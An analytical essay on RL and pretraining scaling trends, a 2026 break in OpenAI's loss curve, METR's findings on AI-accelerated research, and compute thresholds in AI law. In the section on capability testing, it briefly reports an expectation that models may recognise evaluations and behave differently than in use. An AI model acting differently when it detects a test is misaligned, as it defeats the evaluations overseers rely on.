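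RL also extracts little information from each FLOP, as Ord discusses in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, but in Khatri and colleagues' standard RL setup, it could write about 14,000 tokens and receive only a right-or-wrong grade, which carries at most one bit of information.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepted part of this argument, agreeing that extra inference often seems to be the more efficient choice for tasks that a model can already solve with enough thinking. But RL can also make it possible to solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before. Epoch AI added that there was little data on RL scaling, that RL methods had probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, and that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls quickly.

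The sigmoid is a further reason not to extrapolate Ord's ratio very far. With B = 2, a tenfold increase in RL compute centered on the midpoint takes a model from 9% of its total gain to 91%, and the next tenfold increase adds only about 9 percentage points. The amount of RL compute needed to match a given increase in inference compute therefore depends on where a model is on its curve. Developers can also start a new curve with harder problems or a better recipe.

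In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025), Josh You forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest total training budgets, perhaps within a year. Its growth would then have to slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year. Starting from its share in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and growing tenfold every four months, RL compute would match pretraining compute in about six months.

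Growth in RL compute almost certainly slowed. At the earlier pace, RL compute would have risen 100,000-fold between o3's release in April 2025 and December 2026. But Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed using less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. If that total includes RL, RL compute could have grown 100,000-fold only if it started below 10^21 FLOP, which is implausibly little for a leading model. Developers rarely publish how they divide compute between pretraining and RL, so the actual growth rate is unknown.

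The index gives mixed evidence on whether capability growth slowed. From o1-mini in September 2024 to o3 seven months later, the best score rose by about 10 points. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.4 a score of 156 in March 2026, only about 9 points above o3 after another eleven months. That looks like the slowdown Ord expected, but GPT-5.4's uncertainty range runs from 154 to 164, and the upper end would mean no slowdown. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models also gained about 13.6 points a year through Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 was still on that trend.

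Ord was right that inference budgets would have to grow, and AISI's tests have used tens of millions of tokens per task. The expectation that overall progress would slow has held up less well. It was based on the view that gains from pretraining had stalled, but *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

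## The 2026 break in the pretraining-loss trend

In late 2024, many people came to believe that pretraining had stalled. News reports said that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, in February 2025, but many reviewers thought the improvement was too small to justify the much higher price. OpenAI removed the model from its API less than five months later.

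Loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 support part of this account. The loss of its pretrained models changed little between 2023 and 2025. But GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, so more pretraining was still improving predictions. In early 2026, the loss began to fall much faster.

### OpenAI's loss series

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict data, and that developers should therefore track how well their models predict. OpenAI's chart shows the log-perplexity of 13 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Log-perplexity is the same as the loss, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. OpenAI tested all the models on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training.

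overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values, and the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), gives the figure for an unreleased model. The table adds the losses of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from the previous section and converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token.

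| Base model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 42% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 48% |

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. That forecast has much weaker support than a forecast of the loss itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

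Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at METR plotted the losses against release date and fitted two joined straight lines, leaving the unreleased model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

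Extending the slow line from a loss of 0.90 in February 2026 would have put OpenAI at 0.76 in mid-2032, but OpenAI reached that loss within the year.

The slow line, however, averages one large early improvement with a long flat stretch. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, which is more than three and a half years of progress at 0.022 a year. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The 2026 fall therefore looks less unusual next to the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than next to the average.

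### Why the break does not refute a scaling law

OpenAI's chart shows a time trend, not a scaling law. If a company kept its pretraining budget level for two years and then raised it sharply, its models' loss would stay flat and then drop, even if every model lay exactly on the same curve of loss against compute.

OpenAI's budgets do not appear to have grown steadily. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the early part of the steep fall only returned OpenAI to a loss it had reached a year before with a larger model.

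Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining kept improving while attention was on reinforcement learning, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. Testing a scaling law requires that plot, which OpenAI has not published.

### Delayed scale-up, then catch-up

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information already explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described an around-March 2026 model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research, and then used the computing power it had built up in the meantime to train one or more larger models.

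The timing is plausible because gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra, or a model sharing its pretraining, followed Spud by five to six months, and a company's largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates. gw calls this account "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

By a rough calculation, a two-year backlog could account for the whole fall in loss without any increase in the pace of research. Suppose that reducible loss on OpenAI's code falls with an exponent of 0.155, as in the original Chinchilla formula. Going from a loss of 0.90 to 0.76 would then take 8 times as much effective compute, which counts both larger budgets and better methods, if the floor is 0.4, 16 times if it is 0.5, and 58 times if it is 0.6. If budgets normally grow fourfold a year and methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, a two-year backlog would multiply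 effective compute by about 125, which is enough at any of these floors.

The result depends on the floor, which is unknown. If the floor were 0.7, the same fall would take more than 2,000 times the effective compute, which is more than a two-year backlog could provide. But OpenAI expects its models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so it presumably believes the floor is lower.

Larger compute budgets were probably not enough by themselves to bring the loss down to 0.76. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed, its loss fell by only about 0.027 for that increase. This implies an exponent of roughly 0.03, assuming a floor of 0.5. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed more than a million times GPT-4o's compute to reach 0.76. Either GPT-4.5 was an unusually poor run or the recipe improved a great deal afterwards, and gw's account is consistent with both.

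### Better methods, or AI speeding up research

A breakthrough in algorithms or training data would also produce a sudden fall in loss. Unlike in gw's account, the improvement would be new rather than a backlog of ordinary advances released together. If the new recipe only shifted the curve, the loss would drop once and then resume falling at its old pace. If it increased the exponent, the advantage would keep growing as budgets rose. OpenAI's losses by date are not enough to distinguish between these cases, and a series of separate improvements could look much the same.

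Another possibility is that AI systems are now doing enough of the research to speed it up. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) writes in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) that OpenAI reports its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. It also says that Codex, its coding agent, contributed to insights about pretraining.

Given these figures, AI assistance explains the later models better than it explains the start of the break. If a model came out in February or March, OpenAI must have designed and trained it some months before that, when its agents were presumably worse than they were in March. If AI assistance is now the main cause, the loss should keep falling quickly, perhaps even faster, as the agents improve, and other companies with similar agents should see the same thing.

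### Features of the test set

The break might also come partly from how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens raises the loss per token by about 5%, even if the model predicts the code as a whole equally well. At a loss of 0.90, that increase is about 0.045, equal to two years of progress on the slow line. An uncorrected change could have hidden real improvement in 2024, making the flat stretch look flatter than it should. It could not have caused the fall two years later unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

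OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little held-out data. Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is an artifact, partly because recent models train more heavily on code. More training on code would improve a model's score on this test without necessarily improving its predictions of other text.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers evidence against that objection. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, which had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. The test text was newer than the models' training data and fell into three mixes (web text, code and miscellaneous) of three datasets each. After a correction for tokenizer differences, losses on the three mixes correlated strongly.

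Given the correlation, progress on code was probably related to progress elsewhere. But the correlation was sometimes weaker for individual datasets, OpenAI's test set comes from a single codebase, and none of the 19 models came from OpenAI's closed series. The test set could therefore still exaggerate the size of the break.

### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's pretraining losses. METR then updated its analysis and, according to Techkoll, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different test data, so their values and slopes are not directly comparable.

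The contrast favors gw's account of OpenAI. A company that had not fallen behind on pretraining would have no backlog to clear, so its curve should bend less. But if Anthropic's loss did fall faster in 2026, something must also have improved there, and OpenAI's delay cannot be the whole explanation.

### Did AI speed up progress at Anthropic?

METR had already examined Anthropic's progress for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

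METR's main measure was Anthropic's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

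METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

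The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), based on each company's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have been the cause both times. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

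This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, because OpenAI's faster pace would already be included in the earlier baseline.

Timing is the weak point of nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, but the explanation requires that it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale only later that year. Anthropic has not published the compute figures needed to confirm this. Reinforcement learning also cannot explain a faster fall in pretraining loss, at Anthropic or OpenAI, because it comes after pretraining.

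The shape of Anthropic's trend is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a one-time jump with Mythos, Anthropic's larger model family, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently doubled. Some of that growth could come from hiring.

Reinforcement learning and AI assistance could both have contributed. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks that AI labor has already about doubled the pace of progress, but that part of the recent gain came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

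### No matching break in the capability indices

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break in early 2026, although capability indices should have jumped then if a lower loss makes models more capable. At the rate seen between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a drop in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would add 50 points to Anthropic's index, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, and both indices let models use tokens flexibly. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of tokens before 2026 and more from pretraining since then, so the index could rise steadily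 even though the loss did not fall steadily. METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

The earlier half of the explanation has good support. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 152 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, more than 20 points higher. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress around the arrival of reasoning models. Only the measure based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of test, but the limit on attempts also gives models less room to benefit from extra output.

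The later half is harder to support, because it requires that gains from better token use slowed just as pretraining sped up. Ivanov's open models show no such trade-off. Their index scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, about half the overall rate of 13.3, so falling loss seems to explain much of the rest. If OpenAI's models behaved the same way, a sevenfold faster fall in loss should have been easy to see.

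The indices may also be poor at showing sudden changes. dprkay suggests that they could be biased toward straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to existing models and developers train their models with benchmarks in mind. Giving OpenAI's models from 2024 to 2026 a test with a fixed, small token budget would help check METR's explanation. If it is right, scores should have risen slowly at first and then sharply in 2026.

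### The data that would decide

| Explanation for OpenAI's break | Loss against training compute | Loss on other text | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed scale-up and catch-up | Much larger budgets, plus about two years of normal gains in efficiency | Similar break | The fall slows once the backlog is gone |
| Breakthrough in algorithms or data | New models well below the old curve | Similar break, unless the change was mainly more code | The fall slows unless the exponent changed or more breakthroughs follow |
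| AI speeding up research | Each new model further below the old curve | Similar break | The fall stays fast or becomes faster |
| Features of the test set | Unusually large gains on this code | Little or no break | Progress follows changes in the share of code |

The most useful figure would be the pretraining compute of each of the 13 models. If the losses lie close to one curve when plotted against compute, larger budgets explain the break. Losses on recent web text, books and other companies' code would show how much of the break is specific to OpenAI's test set.

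Neither of these would distinguish a backlog of old ideas from faster research. To do that, OpenAI could train small models with the recipes it had in each year from 2023 to 2026, using the same compute for each. Steady improvement that began well before 2026 would suggest a backlog, while improvement concentrated in the latest recipes would suggest faster research. The runs would take little compute, but they would have to cover several scales because some methods help large models much more than small ones.

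Future models will provide some evidence even if OpenAI publishes nothing else about its training. A fall in the loss from 0.732 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take about two and a half to four months at 0.156 a year, but one and a half to two and a half years at the pre-2026 rate.

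## Compute thresholds in law: what the record implies for rules set in FLOP

Several laws use a training-compute threshold to decide which AI models need extra oversight. Lawmakers who set such a threshold assume that models trained with more compute are more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous. Scaling laws support the first assumption, but only among models that share an architecture and training method. A legal threshold applies the same number to every developer's models, however they are designed and trained, for as long as the law is in force.

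### The rules and what they count

| Rule | Compute threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
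| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 FLOP, according to David Sacks | Draft, which Anthropic says it will revise |

Under the EU AI Act (2024), regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, work to reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in this category. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, for example because of its benchmark results or number of users, and it can change the threshold.

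The EU counts the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers may estimate compute from chip usage or from the model's design, using formulas such as 6ND, with an error of up to 30%. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

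President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order, but California and New York used the same 10^26 figure in their own laws.

California's SB 53 (2025) counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes toward its threshold. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's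 law.

Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The 10^25 figure comes from a post by former Trump administration AI adviser David Sacks, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

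Anthropic's draft AI bill would override the California and New York laws (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), AI safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the text.

### How changes in method weaken the link

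A developer with a better architecture or training method can stay below a threshold and still match an older model that exceeded it. Mixture-of-experts models are one example, because these laws count operations and only the parameters active for each token add to the count. Pretraining Kimi K2, which has about a trillion total parameters, took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold. Its larger successor, K3, would cross that threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens.

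Over-training has the opposite effect, because it uses more compute to reach the same loss. By Gadre and colleagues' formula, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at 640 tokens per parameter is only as good as one trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. The first model is at the EU threshold and the second is well below it, but the first has about 51 billion parameters and the second about 160 billion, so the first takes much less compute to run and is easier to distribute. If the main danger is misuse by people with modest hardware, counting the extra training compute may be useful even though it adds nothing to capability.

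RL weakens the link between compute and capability more seriously. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI notes that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. OpenAI's o1 then scored 77% on the GPQA science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that its reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

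A developer could therefore pretrain a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, add a tenth as much RL compute, and still finish below 10^26. The EU's rule on modified models has a similar gap. Estimates of the RL compute used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero range from 3.75% of pretraining compute, cited by Khatri and colleagues, to 20%, from Epoch AI. Both are below the rule's one-third threshold, although the RL raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. A company that trained another developer's open model in the same way would generally not take on a provider's duties.

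Some of the compute behind a model can come from training a different model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Most rules count only the student's training. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

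Synthetic data raises the same problem. Generating it for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. The EU counts this compute, but the revoked US order did not. Epoch AI adds that current rules leave out the compute for reward models, which score a model's answers during RL.

Training-compute thresholds also don't account for gains in capability after release. A model can do more with a larger token budget, a web browser or tools for running code, none of which adds to its training compute.

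### How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated

If methods become g times as efficient every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 1/log₁₀(g) years. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table compares this rate with a threefold rate and the 2.1-fold rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

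| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 FLOP does what took 10^26 | Compute needed after three years for what took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 3 times | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2.1 times | 37 months | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

President Biden signed the order in October 2023, just over three years ago. At the threefold rate, a model trained today with just under 10^26 FLOP is as capable as one that would have needed about 3 × 10^27 then. At the sixfold rate, it would have needed about 2.6 × 10^28. So although California and New York copied the order's number, their threshold is a much looser limit on capability than the order's was when Biden signed it.

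The sixfold estimate uses benchmark scores, so it can include gains from better data and post-training. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate mostly covers model design and the split between parameters and data. A law about what models can do needs the broader measure, although developers who train with benchmarks in mind may inflate it.

Both rates may overstate how quickly capabilities become available at lower compute, because some methods help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. A gain measured at 10^26 FLOP would then only partly carry over to models trained with 10^25. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so smaller developers may not have access to them for some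 time.

Training budgets are growing, so more models cross a fixed threshold each year, while models just below it become more capable. Lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep covering only the leading models, but lower it to keep covering the same capabilities. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, doing the latter would require the EU to lower its threshold from 10^25 to about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP within two years. That is close to 10^23, the level the Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so the strictest rules would apply to a large share of general-purpose models.

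### What has happened so far

In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26, each with 90% confidence. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. For the total to fall within the forecast range, developers would have to release about 21 to 79 more each year through 2028.

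It is too early to score that forecast, and it may be hard to score even in 2028. Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so these counts depend on outside estimates. Anthropic has said that estimates for its models tend to be too high. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases far less.

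McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models began with 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training. In a reply there, he halved an estimate of the hardware involved from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000.

Anthropic's statement is the clearest evidence so far that a 10^26 FLOP threshold misses important models. Under SB 53, a model below that level is not a frontier model, so its developer does not have to publish a transparency report when releasing it. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The EU's lower threshold covers any Claude model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but Anthropic has not said how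 many models that includes.

The disclosure also affects Sacks's objection to the federal draft. In October, he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. On 30 November, he added that 10^25 FLOP was about 100 times below leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That comparison holds only if leading models use about 10^27 FLOP. If some models that advance the frontier use less than 10^26, the proposed threshold is less than a factor of ten below them.

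Sacks's worry about smaller companies is harder to dismiss. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. As chips improve, more companies will be able to afford such runs. But their compliance costs would depend on the duties attached to the threshold. A revenue test like California's could protect small companies without exempting efficient models built by large ones.

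Operation counts also become less informative as chips change. The US rules count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although chips can perform more 8-bit operations in the same time. Nesov puts the ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed at 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips, up from the usual 2. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic and uses the time saved for more training can reach the legal threshold several times faster on the same hardware.

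More efficient training may be a bigger problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in AI algorithms while monitoring every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If dangerous training takes less compute than the proposal assumes, smaller, unmonitored clusters may be enough for it. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP.

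### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look, and should use other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Compute suits the first task because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and a developer that cuts its compute to escape the rules normally gets a worse model. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts most small developers.

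RL and distillation weaken the argument that compute thresholds are hard to evade. A developer can now cut pretraining and recover much of the lost capability with cheaper methods, and would often want to do so anyway to save money. Heim and Koessler's other points hold up better. No one can test a model before it exists, but a planned training run already has a compute budget, so regulators can get involved early.

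Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work. One of Hooker's examples is that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, an open model released the year before. Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train by the 6ND rule, and Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10^24, so a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered only Falcon, the weaker model. Hooker suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

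Epoch AI's criticism falls between these positions. Epoch AI identifies three problems: some kinds of training compute add far more capability than others, current rules leave out some of the compute behind a model, and a model's abilities in use also depend on tools and inference-time compute. If more efficient pretraining were the only change, regulators could update the threshold from time to time. But nobody knows how much each kind of compute contributes or how they interact, so no reliable formula exists for a better total. Epoch AI still thinks compute can help identify which models deserve scrutiny, because new capabilities will probably continue to appear first among the models with the largest budgets.

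That prediction has had mixed results. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5, and some frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. But all of these models came from companies that also train very large ones. The record therefore supports using compute to find the leading developers more than using it to find their most capable models.

Toby Ord raised a further objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If a model below a threshold can match one above it by using more compute for each answer, a limit on training compute no longer limits what people can do with the model. At first, few people could afford the extra compute. But developers can train a model on the results of its own long reasoning, so that it needs less reasoning next time. The EU's count would include the compute used to generate this synthetic data, but a rule that counted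 only pretraining would not.

How much these failures matter depends on what a threshold triggers. If developers only have to report and test models above it, covering a few harmless ones adds little burden, so regulators can set the threshold low. Covering a harmless model or missing a dangerous one does much more harm when developers need permission to release any model above the threshold. The EU can also add individual models that fall below its threshold. California's law doesn't give regulators that power, and its threshold is ten times higher.

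### Moving thresholds and rules for developers

A threshold could instead move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would address Sacks's concern about small companies, because the threshold would rise as the leading developers used more compute.

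A threshold set relative to the largest training run does not limit the capability of exempt models. If the largest compute budgets grow fourfold each year and methods become three times as efficient, the best exempt model improves each year as if its compute had grown twelvefold. A model could also become exempt, even if it is no less dangerous than before, just because a competitor trained a bigger one. Regulators would need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

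Another option is to regulate the company instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development. A company that spends enough would be covered whether the money went into pretraining, RL, a teacher model or synthetic data. Regulators would not have to decide how to add these up, and the rules could apply to models that the company uses only internally.

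California's revenue test does part of this, but it applies only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would set requirements according to a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

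A rule based on company size would have covered Anthropic no matter how little compute an individual Claude model took, so it fits recent evidence better than a threshold of 10^26 FLOP per model. But a revenue test misses a rich laboratory that has not yet sold anything, and both revenue and spending tests miss a small group that makes another company's open model dangerous through cheap further training. Spending thresholds also become outdated, because the same money buys more compute and better methods every year.

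### Testing capability directly

Regulators could test what each model can do instead of using compute as a proxy. Tests can reveal the effects of RL, distillation and better data without anyone counting the compute behind them. But developers can test a model only once they have at least partly trained it, and testing every new model thoroughly would be expensive. Regulators would still need a cheap way to decide which models to test, and compute is an obvious choice.

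The results also depend on how the tests are run. A low token budget can make a model look unable to do something it can do with a larger one, as AISI found with a simulated cyberattack. Regulators would have to specify the budget and the tools, and revise both as users' spending grows. Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), also expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated. A model that recognizes a test might behave differently than it would in use.

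Anthropic's draft bill relies heavily on this kind of testing. Independent evaluators would examine companies and their models, and would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Hashim's main criticism is that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not defer to the evaluators' findings.

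These weaknesses are specific to one draft, but they show that replacing a compute threshold with a capability test shifts the problem to choosing the test and the tester, which may give companies more room to influence the outcome.

### Limits on pretraining loss

When OpenAI published its loss series in November 2026, Pachocki proposed using loss to help pace AI development. Developers would agree on common limits based on loss "and other measurements", and would not exceed one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki did not commit to a specific limit.

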